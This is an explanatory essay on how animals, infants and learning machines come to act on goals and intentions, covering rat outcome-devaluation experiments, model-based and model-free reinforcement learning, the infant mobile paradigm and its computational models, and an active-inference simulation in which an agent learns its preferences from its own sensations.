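# How learning agents come to have goals and intentions, and what imitation and watching others contribute

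## What does it mean to act on a goal or an intention?

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a computer program. Some agents act to bring about particular outcomes, many of which they did not pursue at first. A newborn does not reach for a cup to drink from it, and a robot controller or neural network whose settings are still random does not work towards any particular outcome. After enough learning, children pursue goals of their own, and some machines at least behave as if they do.

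Researchers have proposed that agents may acquire goals and intentions through reward, by discovering that their own movements have effects, or by coming to prefer whatever has become familiar. An agent may also copy other agents, adopt the ends they seem to pursue, or infer from its own past behaviour what it must have wanted. Testing any of these explanations requires agreed definitions of "goal" and "intention", and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have used both words loosely. The most workable definitions come from experiments on rats.

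### A lever and a chain

Suppose a hungry rat can press a lever, which usually delivers sugar solution, or pull a chain, which usually delivers a food pellet. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) divides what the rat needs to make this choice into two parts. The transition function is the rat's set of beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The reward function gives each outcome a number, which is positive if the rat wants the outcome, negative if it wants to avoid it, and zero if it does not care. The value of an action is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

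Suppose pressing the lever gives sugar nine times in ten, pulling the chain gives a pellet just as often, and the rat values sugar at 10 and pellets at 6. Pressing is then worth 9 and pulling 5.4, so the rat should press. If an experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat has to revise its transition function. If the rat instead drinks sugar water until it wants no more, its reward function changes but its beliefs about the lever do not. In either case the rat may stop pressing, and an observer who sees only that cannot tell whether it has stopped expecting sugar from the lever or stopped wanting sugar.

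The reward function also lets us separate ends from means. For Rigoli, an end is an outcome with value of its own. An outcome without such value can still matter as a means, as opening the fridge does for someone who wants the chocolate inside. Some outcomes are both, such as running for a person who enjoys it and also does it to stay healthy. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it blurs this distinction. We would ordinarily say that a volunteer in a laboratory task has the goal of answering correctly, but the volunteer may not care about correct answers in themselves and may only want to avoid boredom or impress the experimenter.

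### Goal-directed actions and habits

A rat that weighs up sugar and pellets in this way is performing a goal-directed action. It presses the lever because it expects a certain outcome and values that outcome now. The rat could instead press out of habit, in which case the sight of the lever triggers the press because pressing was rewarded before, regardless of how much the rat values the sugar now.

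Computer scientists draw a closely related distinction within reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each step, as Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains, the system receives the current state of its environment, produces an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. What it learns is a policy, a rule for picking actions in each situation, and the best policy is the one that brings in the most reward over time. A model-based learner gets there by keeping a transition function and a reward function and combining them whenever it has to choose. A model-free learner skips the model. It can store a single number, Q, for each action in each state, and correct it after each attempt by a fraction of the error

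R + γQ(next state, next action) − Q(this state, this action),

where R is the reward just received and γ a discount on later reward. The number for pressing the lever might settle at 9. Nothing in that 9 records that the reward was sugar, so if sugar turns disgusting overnight the number is still 9 in the morning, and it falls only after more pressing with worse results. Rigoli treats "goal-directed" and "model-based" as two names for the same thing. The match between habits and model-free learning is looser, since a bare link from situation to movement needs no stored value at all.

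The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues turned the distinction into two criteria. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue that an action should be explained by a goal only if experiments show that it rests on a belief about what the action brings about and a desire for that result. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives a working version of these criteria, in which the action must change when its causal link to the outcome changes and also when the value of the outcome changes.

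Experimenters usually test the belief by contingency degradation. In the procedure described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. Animals then press less, which suggests they had been keeping track of what pressing did.

Much behaviour that looks purposeful is not action on a goal. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of them, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it, and they performed well. For the other 20, it moved twice as far, so each step towards the cup left it one step further away. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it,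 but they kept approaching. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that this need not be evidence against the chicks having a belief, because approaching still worked perhaps 30% of the time, which might be enough for a chick to keep believing that approaching food gets you food.

Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and that pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pecking died away, the food returned, and the pecking started again, through two full cycles in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without a peck should have weakened that belief, but those trials brought the pecking back. This seems a good reply, at least for pigeons, because the signal was drawing the pecks and the consequences of pecking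 were not guiding them.

### Taking the value out of an outcome

To test for the desire, experimenters make the outcome worthless and see whether the animal stops working for it. Christopher Adams and Dickinson did this in 1981 with hungry rats they had trained to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Away from the lever, they made the rats ill with injections of lithium chloride. One group became ill after eating the pellets. The comparison group became ill after eating a different food, which they had been getting without pressing the lever, so they felt just as sick but had no reason to stop wanting the pellets. Then all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

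The rats that had turned against the pellets pressed less. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe this result as the first report of the effect with illness. It was important to leave the food out of the test. Had pellets arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, as a model-free learner would. Without pellets, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing gives pellets and that pellets are revolting. If they had relied only on a stored value for pressing, that value would have dropped at the same rate in both groups.

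Robert Rescorla trained rats to earn pellets with one action and sucrose solution with another, paired one of the foods with illness, and then let the rats choose between the actions. They cut back on the action that had produced the food now linked to illness. A general distaste for the chamber would not explain this, since it would affect both actions. Developmental psychologists have since adapted devaluation tests for young children.

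Bernard Balleine found a complication in 1992. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and then some of them ate their fill while the others stayed hungry. When the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, as they would if pressing were a habit. But when pressing produced food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials. Rigoli's interpretation is that they still valued the food because they had only ever eaten it when hungry, and had to eat it when full to learn that it was worth little to them in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning, and Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the basic result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Part of the reward function therefore comes from experience, even for a biological reward like food.

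Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Rescorla's rats changed their choices after a single bout of illness, with no chance to taste the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how close an action was to the food, and trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose. After one pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats cut back on the second action, the one just before the sucrose, but performed the first as often as before. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness also cut back on the first. The researchers concluded that a nearby reward attracts the animal directly and that illness weakens this attraction at once, while earlier steps depend on a value the animal has to learn by tasting. Some rats seem not to need this learning at all. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts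 two studies. In one, thirsty rats acted as if they did not know that sugar water is especially satisfying to a thirsty animal, unless they had already drunk it when thirsty. In the other, salt-deprived rats acted as if they knew that salt water would be especially satisfying, though they had never tasted it while salt-deprived.

Balleine's full rats also show how easily the test can mislead, since an animal that keeps working for a "devalued" outcome may be acting from habit or may still want the outcome. Heavily trained rats do often keep working even after they could learn that the food is now bad. This effect has been hard to show in people. In one well-known experiment, volunteers who had practised for three days kept working for a snack they had just eaten to excess, while those who had practised for one day cut back, but three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two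 of those studies, many volunteers ignored the devaluation after either amount of training, and some researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snacks had not lost their value, because nobody had to eat their winnings right away. They replaced food with money and made one of the two outcomes cost money instead of earning it. Among the 107 students in the main analysis, extra training made no difference, and most stopped responding for the outcome that lost them money. Those who kept responding tended to be students for whom the devaluation had worked badly, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. So evidence that an agent is acting only from habit is weak unless someone has checked that the outcome is worthless to that individual.

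### What an intention adds to a desire

A rat that passes both tests has shown that it wants sugar and knows how to get it, but not that it has decided on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes acting intentionally, acting with a further intention, and intending to do something later. Intention differs most clearly from desire in the last case, where a person can intend to do something for weeks without yet acting.

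Some philosophers have tried to reduce such an intention to a combination of desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman rejected the reduction in *Two Faces of Intention* and summarized his alternative in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), using the example of a plan to fly home on Sunday evening. Wanting to fly home would leave everything open, but intending to do so means that he has to work out how to get to the airport, and it limits his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he also plans to see an old friend then, so he only needs to compare the speed and cost of taking a cab or a bus after the meeting. A person can want both to catch the limousine and to see the friend, but can't sensibly plan on both while knowing that they clash.

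Intentions also resist reconsideration. Someone might choose the theatre over a piano concert, then find at the door that tickets cost more than expected. If they decided afresh, they might now choose the concert. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs. On that view, a change in the facts leaves no general reason to stick to the plan. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other arrangements made around the first decision, so it can be reasonable to carry on with a plan that one would have dropped after reconsidering it. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe doubt that intention is a separate state of mind, and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. They too accept that intention involves commitment and is more than the strongest desire of the moment.

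The rat experiments therefore test for less than an intention. A machine that recalculated the best action every second could pass a devaluation test without committing to any plan. To find an intention in Bratman's sense, we would have to watch the agent for longer and see whether it fills in the missing steps of its plan, rules out options that conflict with the plan, and sticks to it when circumstances change slightly.

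### Whether goals are really there

All this assumes that a belief or a desire is a real state inside the animal, which an experiment can detect or fail to detect. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) instead defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. On this view, a successful prediction is enough to justify the ascription. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, an alternative to predicting from physics or from design. It is very useful to suppose that a bird wants to get away from a cat, but someone who knows how a thermostat works gains little by adding that it wants the room to be warm.

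Heyes and Dickinson thought that talk of goals and wants was far too hard to refute, since people will readily say even that a sunflower wants the light. They argued that anyone who believes goals are real has to state when an explanation by goals would be wrong. They also argued that everyday surroundings are a poor place to test such explanations, because evolution has made even mindless behaviour fit those surroundings. Researchers have to change what actions lead to, as the runway and cancelled-food experiments did.

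In practice the two sides agree more often than one might expect. If a chick keeps chasing a food cup that it could reach by backing away, this counts against a realist claim that its goal is to eat. It also contradicts the prediction of anyone who assumed the chick would act sensibly to get food. Some researchers have built numerical measures of goal-directedness based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. The two sides disagree about a pair of systems that behave alike in every situation, when one plans and the other looks up its responses in a vast table. Dennett's original definition applies equally to both, while a realist thinks they differ in a way that behaviour alone cannot reveal.

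### Learning from what others do

Learners can also pick up behaviour from others. Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, uses "imitation" in a narrow sense, to mean copying the form of someone's body movement. A girl imitates her father if she sees him wrap his whole hand round a toy block and, because she saw this, wraps hers round it in the same way. Emulation means reproducing the effect of an action on objects. Someone who sees a potato pushed across a plate with a fork can emulate this by getting their own potato to the same place, even if they hold the fork quite differently.

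Two engineering methods differ in a similar way. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. A policy cloned from recordings of a rat pressing its lever for sugar would press the lever. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead produce a reward function that assigns value to sugar, and a planner using that function would switch to the chain if the sugar moved there. The recordings alone are equally consistent with the rat valuing pressing for its own sake, so distinguishing the two explanations requires further assumptions or more varied behaviour. A system can also infer the rat's goal without adopting it.

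## How do infants begin to act for an effect?

Babies kick, wave their arms and make fists from birth, apparently without trying to achieve anything. Before they can act for an effect, they have to learn which movements have which effects. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described how this happens in *The Origins of Intelligence in Children* (1936), relying largely on observations of his own three children.

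### From a lucky accident to a means

Piaget's sequence begins with reflexes such as sucking. From about one month, babies who happen to do something that feels interesting, such as getting a thumb into their mouth, try to do it again. Piaget called this a circular reaction. From about four months, babies also repeat effects outside their own bodies, so a baby who shakes a rattle by accident will shake it again. At around eight months they begin to use one familiar action as a means to another, such as pushing a cushion aside to grasp the toy behind it. Early in their second year they vary their actions to see what happens, and may discover that pulling a rug brings a toy within reach. Piaget thought that from about 18 months they can sometimes work out a new means before trying it.

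Piaget thought that clearly intentional action begins when a baby moves a cushion to get a toy, because the baby must already want the toy. A baby with a rattle comes across the effect first and only then wants it again. Piaget's notes on his son Laurent make this distinction less clear. When Laurent was 2 months and 27 days old, Piaget connected the boy's right arm to a rattle with a string. The first shake frightened Laurent, but he soon swung his right arm regularly while his left hardly moved, and Piaget wrote that "conscious coordination seems definite" (quoted in Kelso, 2016, *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency*). *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) reports instead that Piaget took Laurent's arm movements at two months for expressions of joy. The difference matters because a baby who is merely excited by a moving toy should move all over, while a baby who has noticed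 the string can move just one arm.

Piaget described when infants start to act for effects. The much older ideomotor theory, which William James made well known in 1890, offers a two-step mechanism. First, a baby moves more or less at random, and each time a movement has a noticeable effect, the brain strengthens a link between the command for the movement and the perception of the effect. Later the link also works in reverse, so that thinking of the effect starts the movement. *The case of CAUSE* describes the forward direction of such a link, in which the command to move an arm also activates an expectation of seeing the mobile move. That lets a baby predict what a movement will do, but choosing a movement for its effect requires the reverse direction too.

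There is some evidence that infants form two-way links between actions and their effects. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, experiments with infants of 7, 9, 12 and 18 months found such links, but effects influenced infants' choice of action only after 12 months of age. In another study, 8-month-olds learned to use a rattle and later heard its sound. An electrical rhythm over the brain's movement areas, which normally weakens when a person moves, weakened more for this sound than for other familiar or unfamiliar sounds.

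These results do not show that the infants wanted to hear the rattle. The sound could have triggered the movement that used to produce it, just as a lever triggers a rat's habitual press. The theory explains how the thought of an effect could start a movement, but not why a baby would think of that effect or value it.

### A ribbon and a mobile

The best-known experiments on this subject began at home, when the American psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier was studying for her exams and trying to stop her six-week-old son from crying. As Sen and Gredebäck tell it, she tied his foot to the mobile above him with the silk belt of her dress. He kicked more while the belt connected him to the mobile, and stopped when it did not. One reviewer of her first paper objected that a cockroach could learn as much, and another that Piaget had said babies could not do this. The paper eventually appeared in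 1969, and more than a hundred others followed.

In the usual version, the baby lies in a crib with a ribbon tied round one ankle. For the first three minutes, the other end is tied to an empty stand, which gives a baseline rate of kicking. For the next nine minutes, it is tied to the mobile's stand, so harder or more frequent kicks move the mobile more. The experimenter then moves the ribbon back to the empty stand for three minutes. In the original experiment, babies doubled or tripled their kicking within a few minutes of being able to move the mobile.

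A moving mobile might make a baby kick more even if the baby has not noticed that kicking moves it. Some experiments therefore include a control group whose mobile moves about as often, but independently of what the baby does. If babies whose kicks move the mobile still kick more than the control group, the link between movement and effect must matter. Researchers can also compare how much a baby moves the limb connected to the mobile with how much it moves the others.

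Babies become more active from about two months, but studies disagree about when they begin to move the connected limb more than the others. Rovee-Collier and colleagues found that 3-month-olds kicked more with the connected leg, and switched legs when the experimenters moved the ribbon to the other one. Hama Watanabe and Gentaro Taga found that 2-month-olds moved all their limbs more, and that the increase was concentrated in the connected arm only at four months. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025), in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, put the age at which babies reliably favor the connected limb at five to six months. Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement, since Rovee-Collier's team counted kicks by eye and later teams used motion tracking or accelerometers.

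*Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova, 2026) adds evidence for the earlier age. The study tested 26 three-month-old babies in Tajikistan, where families keep infants bound in a cradle for most of the day. The babies' two legs were about equally active at first, but the leg tethered to the mobile became more active than the other as the session went on. So the babies did not need months of free kicking to learn what a kick could do. But only 14 of the 26 met the usual criterion for learning, kicking at least 1.5 times as often as at baseline, and the study had no control group whose mobile moved independently of their kicks.

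Results from laboratories have been weaker than results from homes. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, cite one laboratory study that lost 70% of its babies by the final phase, while similar studies in homes lost at most 5%. In an earlier experiment from the same team, infants aged 4, 6 and 8 months controlled a cartoon face on a screen by moving their arms. Overall, they were not reliably more active than the control group, although their activity rose faster.

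The team then tried to make the connection easier to notice. They gave 6-month-olds bracelets that lit up and played sounds whenever one arm moved sharply enough. They recruited 60 infants and got usable data from 37. Infants who controlled the bracelets moved their arms about 50% more than the control group, and moved the connected arm about 25% more than the other. This is decent evidence that 6-month-olds notice the connection, though the difference between the groups was reliable only in the second and third minutes.

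Many of the classic studies also excluded babies who failed to reach the learning criterion. Sen and Gredebäck cite an analysis in which this removed 15% of infants, and individual studies in which it removed up to half. Keeping only the babies who kicked more guarantees an increase in average kicking. Sen and Gredebäck add that much of the literature came from Rovee-Collier and her collaborators, and that several other groups did not publish because their effects were unreliable. The basic result is probably real, at least by six months, but it is smaller and less universal than the early reports suggest.

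### Simulating the baby

If babies do move the connected limb more, it might be because they want the mobile to move and know how to move it, but several research groups have written simulations that produce similar behaviour in other ways.

Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built the simplest of these. Their "babybot" has four limbs, each with three possible positions, and at each step it can raise a limb, lower it or hold it still. It repeats movements that had an effect, but it cannot represent or predict what its movements do. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, tested a similar agent. Each limb starts with a 20% chance of moving. If a limb moves and the mobile then moves strongly, that limb's chance goes up by 1%, and if the mobile does not respond, the chance goes down by 0.5%. The limb connected to the mobile ends up moving most. This is model-free learning, with the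 mobile's movement as the reward. Zaadnoordijk's team concluded that a rise in activity, even one specific to the connected limb, is not enough to show that babies know they are causing anything.

Scott Kelso and Armin Fuchs also left out predictions, and did not need an explicit reward. In *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (2016), they treat the baby and the mobile as one physical system, described by three equations. The first describes a leg that swings back and forth at its own rhythm and returns to that rhythm after a disturbance. The second describes a mobile that swings when pushed and then gradually comes to rest. The third governs how strongly the two affect each other. Once the ribbon connects them, kicking moves the mobile, the moving mobile stimulates more kicking, and the two settle into a faster shared rhythm. Kelso thinks that a baby in this situation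 suddenly realizes that it can make things happen, and compares the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing. But the equations describe only movement, so they cannot show whether the baby has realized anything.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, looked for such a sudden change by recording the movements of the mobile and the feet of 16 babies aged three to four months. When an experimenter set the mobile moving, the babies moved their feet 34% less than before. This counts against the idea that the sight of a moving mobile simply excites babies into kicking. After the researchers tethered one foot to the mobile, that foot covered about 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute. Picking the most active minute inevitably raises the second figure.

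The pattern over time was more informative. Babies typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for about two. Sloan and colleagues argue that the pauses are useful because a baby who never stopped moving could not rule out that something else was moving the mobile. One boy at first froze whenever the mobile turned, then lay fairly still for a while. About 95 seconds into the tethered phase, he nearly doubled his rate of movement. Another baby increased her activity slowly over six minutes. Both had learned the connection by the usual criterion, but only the boy showed anything like a moment of discovery.

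Nicholas Butko and Javier Movellan had already built a model in which pausing has this purpose. They worked with John Watson, who noticed that babies often coo and smile at a mobile they control, and suspected that the babies treat the mobile as a possible social partner. As Spisak and colleagues describe the model, the simulated baby chooses actions that will reduce its uncertainty about whether something is responding to it, acting and then waiting for a reaction. The model accounted for how infants started and stopped vocalizing at a simple robot that responded to them. Butko and Movellan thought the full calculation was probably impractical for a brain, and that infants would need something simpler.

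The pauses in the mobile data fit this model, but they are weak evidence for it. The babies in Sloan's study also froze when the experimenter was moving the mobile and they had no control over it, so they may have stopped just to look.

### A network that seeks surprises

Spisak and colleagues also built a simulated baby that explores, but with a much simpler calculation. At each step, which stands for a quarter of a second, a small neural network receives five numbers: the current activity of each of four limbs and the response of the mobile. It produces one number that predicts how the mobile will respond next and 600 that are commands to muscles.

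Most of these commands have almost no effect on a given limb. About 25 affect it fully and another 25 partly. One command can affect several limbs, much as tensing the chest also moves the arm. The program combines the commands for each limb, then adds a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to represent the clumsiness of a baby's movements. The result is the limb's new activity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

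Only one limb controls the simulated mobile. In one version, the mobile switches on when that limb's activity passes a threshold, and in the other it responds in proportion to the activity. The program compares the mobile's response with the network's prediction and counts an error above 0.1 as a surprise.

Surprises determine what the network tries next. The program divides each limb's activity into ten bands and keeps an "interest" score for each band. If a movement leads to a surprise, the score for its band jumps to 1. Otherwise the score falls by 0.1. Suppose the band from 0.4 to 0.5 has a score of 0.6. If the limb moves with activity 0.46 and the network correctly predicts what the mobile does, the score drops to 0.5, and another band may now be at least as interesting. If the limb then moves with activity 0.39 and the mobile does something unexpected, the score for the band from 0.3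 to 0.4 jumps to 1.

After each step, the program adjusts the network's connections to reduce the sum of three errors:

(predicted response − actual response)² + (activity − most interesting activity)² + (activity − baseline activity)²

where the second and third terms are averages over the limbs. The first term improves the predictions, the second pushes the limbs towards movements with surprising results, and the third keeps them near a normal level of activity. The first two pull against each other, since a movement becomes less interesting once the network can predict what it does.

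The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each type of mobile. On average, the connected limb became more active than the others, but this took more than a minute, whereas infants seem to do it within the first minute. The simulated babies were also more active overall than a control group whose mobile moved independently, except during roughly the first two minutes with the on/off mobile, when the control group was more active. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it. The on/off mobile made the connected limb easier to find, probably because a small change in activity near the threshold had a large effect on the mobile.

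The team then removed parts of the model to see which ones it needed. Without the first error term, the network could not learn to predict the mobile, and it never singled out the connected limb. Without the second, it also failed, and all the limbs moved less because nothing drove exploration. Removing the third made little difference.

The network also needed some randomness. With almost none, all four limbs behaved so similarly that the network could not learn which one mattered. With three times the normal amount, it had too little control over its limbs to learn much. Reducing the number of muscle commands made more runs fail. About 100 commands were enough for the on/off mobile, but some runs with the proportional mobile failed even with 300.

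Spisak and colleagues suggest that infants may need similar mechanisms. But these tests show only what this network needs, and the babybot finds the right limb without predicting anything. The researchers also chose the learning rate that gave the best match to infant data, so some of the resemblance results from that choice.

The model assigns no value to a moving mobile, which is perhaps what makes it most useful. The network moves the connected limb more because of what it can and cannot predict, and it would do the same if the mobile were dull or unpleasant. Someone watching would probably conclude, wrongly, that the simulated baby wanted to make the mobile move. Xu and Triesch object that designing error terms is much like designing a reward. That may be so, but the reward would then be for surprising movements, regardless of their effect on the mobile.

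### When the ribbon comes off

The babybot, the coupled physical system and the surprise-seeking network all move more when they control the mobile, so we cannot use that result to judge which is most like a baby. They differ more after the mobile is disconnected. Some infants briefly move the limb that had been connected more before they slow down, which psychologists call an extinction burst. The babybot cannot do this, because once the mobile stops responding, each movement makes the next less likely. In Kelso and Fuchs's coupled system, kicking also declines steadily. An agent that predicts the mobile's motion, however, makes a large error when the mobile is disconnected, and might react by moving more.

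If babies keep moving after a mobile is disconnected, that alone does not show that they were moving to make it respond. After Sloan and colleagues untethered their babies, the foot that had controlled the mobile kept moving at about 10.3 metres per minute, as fast as in the busiest minute before. The researchers concluded that the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to restore the connection. But a learner like the babybot also keeps moving for a while, because its tendency to move falls only gradually. Babies also get restless during long sessions, and there was no separate control group to show how much of the movement was due to restlessness. A sharp rise in movement of the previously connected limb alone, followed by a fall, would be harder to explain in either of these ways.

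In Spisak's network, the average over all runs showed a burst with the proportional mobile but not with the on/off mobile, and individual runs varied a great deal. Xu and Triesch got a clearer burst from a different model. Their simulated baby compares how the mobile behaves when a given limb moves with how it behaves in general, and the bigger the difference, the more the baby moves that limb. With this rule alone, the connected limb slowed down as soon as the mobile stopped responding. The burst appeared when Xu and Triesch added a term that increases movement after an improbable outcome. They chose the strength of this term to best fit infant data, so the model shows only that surprise could cause the burst.

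Better evidence comes from a study of brain activity by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, which Xu and Triesch describe. Babies of 3 to 4.5 months learned that moving one limb produced sights and sounds, and then the effects stopped. In some of the babies, scalp electrodes picked up a response that usually follows a break in a familiar pattern, about 200 to 350 milliseconds after they started to move. Only these babies showed a pronounced burst of movement in the connected limb. We would expect this if the burst depends on predicting the effect.

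The burst is one of the less reliable findings in this field and does not appear in many studies. In Karasik's study, babies who had only just come out of the cradle kicked even more after disconnection, while those who had been out for longer kicked less. Both groups fussed and cried more, which might mean they noticed the change or were just tired by then.

Xu and Triesch propose another test that does not depend on the burst. In this test, the mobile moves by itself and stops whenever the baby moves one particular limb. An agent that repeats whatever comes before a moving mobile will learn to keep that limb still. Xu and Triesch's model moves the limb more, because it responds to any difference that a limb makes. They predict that infants will also move the limb more, but have not yet tested this.

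### Do young children act for what they want now?

Even a reliable burst would show only that babies expected the mobile to move. To find out whether children act because they want the result, experimenters have to change how much the children want it, as they did with rats when they made the rats dislike their pellets.

Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson did this in 2008 with children between about 18 months and four years old. The children learned that touching one picture on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching another played clips from a different one. The researchers then showed them one cartoon repeatedly so that they would tire of it. In the test, neither picture played anything. Children from two to four years old touched the picture for the other cartoon more often, but the youngest children did not. Like the rats, the older children had to combine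 what they remembered about each picture with what they now preferred.

In a 2009 study by Ben Kenward and colleagues, infants learned to press a button to get an object out of a box. For some of them, the researchers then increased the object's value before putting it back. At 24 months, these children were more likely to press the button than children for whom the object's value had not changed. At 14 and 19 months, the change in value made no difference.

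Both studies find goal-directed action at around the second birthday, more than a year after Piaget's babies start pushing cushions aside. Younger infants may also be capable of it. Kenward's team pointed out that the younger infants may not have learned what the button produced, or may not have come to want the object more. The problem would lie in choosing actions by their results only if the infants had done both and still failed to put the two together. The tests are also harder than Piaget's situations because the child has to remember an outcome that is out of sight. But Piaget did not check whether a baby would leave the cushion alone after losing interest in the toy, so his observations do not establish that younger babies' actions are goal-directed.

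Older children do not always pass these tests. In *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011), three- to four-year-olds again learned two actions for two cartoons. Some could choose between the actions during training, and in the test they preferred the one for the cartoon they had not tired of. Others had only one action available at a time. They performed the two actions just as often during training, but their preference in the test did not depend on which cartoon they had tired of. The same child may therefore act for a result in one task and out of habit in another, depending on whether the child had a choice while learning.

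## Can goals form without reward?

A baby who has learned that kicking moves a mobile still needs a reason to want the mobile to move. One possibility is that babies come to prefer whatever they are used to, and act to get it back when something changes. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, simulated an infant that works this way. It received no rewards, but when the researchers put a sticker on its arm, it reached for the sticker. They explain that the infant acts to restore its usual sensations, using a learned model of them called a "self-prior".

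### Preferences written as probabilities

The simulation is based on active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, in which agents act to avoid surprise. Surprise here is a number and not a feeling. If an observation o has probability p(o), its surprise is

−ln p(o),

which is zero for an observation that was certain and grows as the observation becomes less likely. An agent can reduce surprise by improving its predictions or by changing what it senses. Someone who expects to be warm and finds the room cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Exact surprise is often too hard to compute, because the agent would have to consider every possible hidden cause of what it senses. Programs therefore usually minimize free energy, which is never lower than surprise and is easier to calculate.

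To choose between plans, the agent has to compare observations it has not made yet. It does this with a list of preferred observations, written as probabilities, so an agent that is meant to stay warm gives "feeling warm" a high probability. Each plan then gets a score called its expected free energy, which in one common form is

Σ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / P(o)] + ambiguity.

Q(o) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, and P(o) is the probability the agent prefers. The sum is zero if the plan would produce exactly the preferred mix of observations, and rises as the expected mix moves away from it. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the agent's observations would be in the situations the plan leads to. Other versions of the formula also favour plans that would teach the agent something. The agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(−score), so lower-scoring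 plans are more likely.

The preferred probabilities therefore determine the agent's goal. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify them. Researchers who test these agents on standard reinforcement learning tasks often treat the task's reward as the preferred observation, which means the agent's designers chose its goal.

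### A sticker on the arm

In Kim and colleagues' model, the agent records how often it has each sensation and comes to prefer the frequent ones. In their full theory, preferences about sensations that matter for survival stay fixed. Otherwise, an infant who was often hungry would come to prefer hunger. The simulations leave out these fixed preferences, so the agent's preferences come only from its experience.

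In the simpler of two versions, the right hand has five possible positions in a row, numbered 0 to 4. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are over the left arm, which has a touch sensor at each. The three sensors have eight on-off combinations, which with five hand positions makes 40 possible observations. At each step the hand can stay still, move left or move right, so there are 81 possible four-step plans. The researchers gave the agent a complete and correct model of what each movement would do.

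At first the agent prefers all 40 observations equally, so every plan has the same score and the agent ignores a sticker. It then makes 10,000 random movements with no sticker on its arm. During these movements, only five of the 40 observations are possible. Either the agent's hand is off the arm and it feels nothing, or its hand is over one of the sensors and it feels a touch there. If the hand spends equal time in each position, each of these observations has a probability of about 0.2 and a surprise of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6.

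The other 35 observations never occur. A probability of zero would make their surprise infinite, so suppose the program starts by counting every observation once. After 10,000 steps, an observation the agent has never made has a probability of 1 in 10,040 and a surprise of about 9.2.

Now suppose the hand is at position 4 and someone puts a sticker at position 1. The agent feels a touch where its hand is not, which has never happened before. Because the agent knows exactly what it will observe under each plan, a plan's score is just the total surprise of those observations. If it stays still for four steps, the total is 4 × 9.2, or 36.8. If it moves left three times and then stays still, it feels both the sticker and its own hand for the first two steps. On the third step its hand covers the sticker, and from then on it feels a single touch where its hand is, as usual. The total surprise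 of this plan is 9.2 + 9.2 + 1.6 + 1.6, or 21.6, and on these numbers the agent is about four million times as likely to choose it as to stay still. If the agent could plan only one step ahead, all its options from position 4 would be equally surprising.

In the simulation, the hand did move to position 1, and when the researchers moved the sticker to position 3, the hand followed. The agent valued its usual sensations and covered the sticker only as a means to them. It was not acting out of curiosity, since it already knew everything about its small world. In Rigoli's terms, the self-prior is a learned reward function in which the value of an observation is the logarithm of its probability. So the goal formed without anyone delivering a reward, although the agent still assigned values to outcomes.

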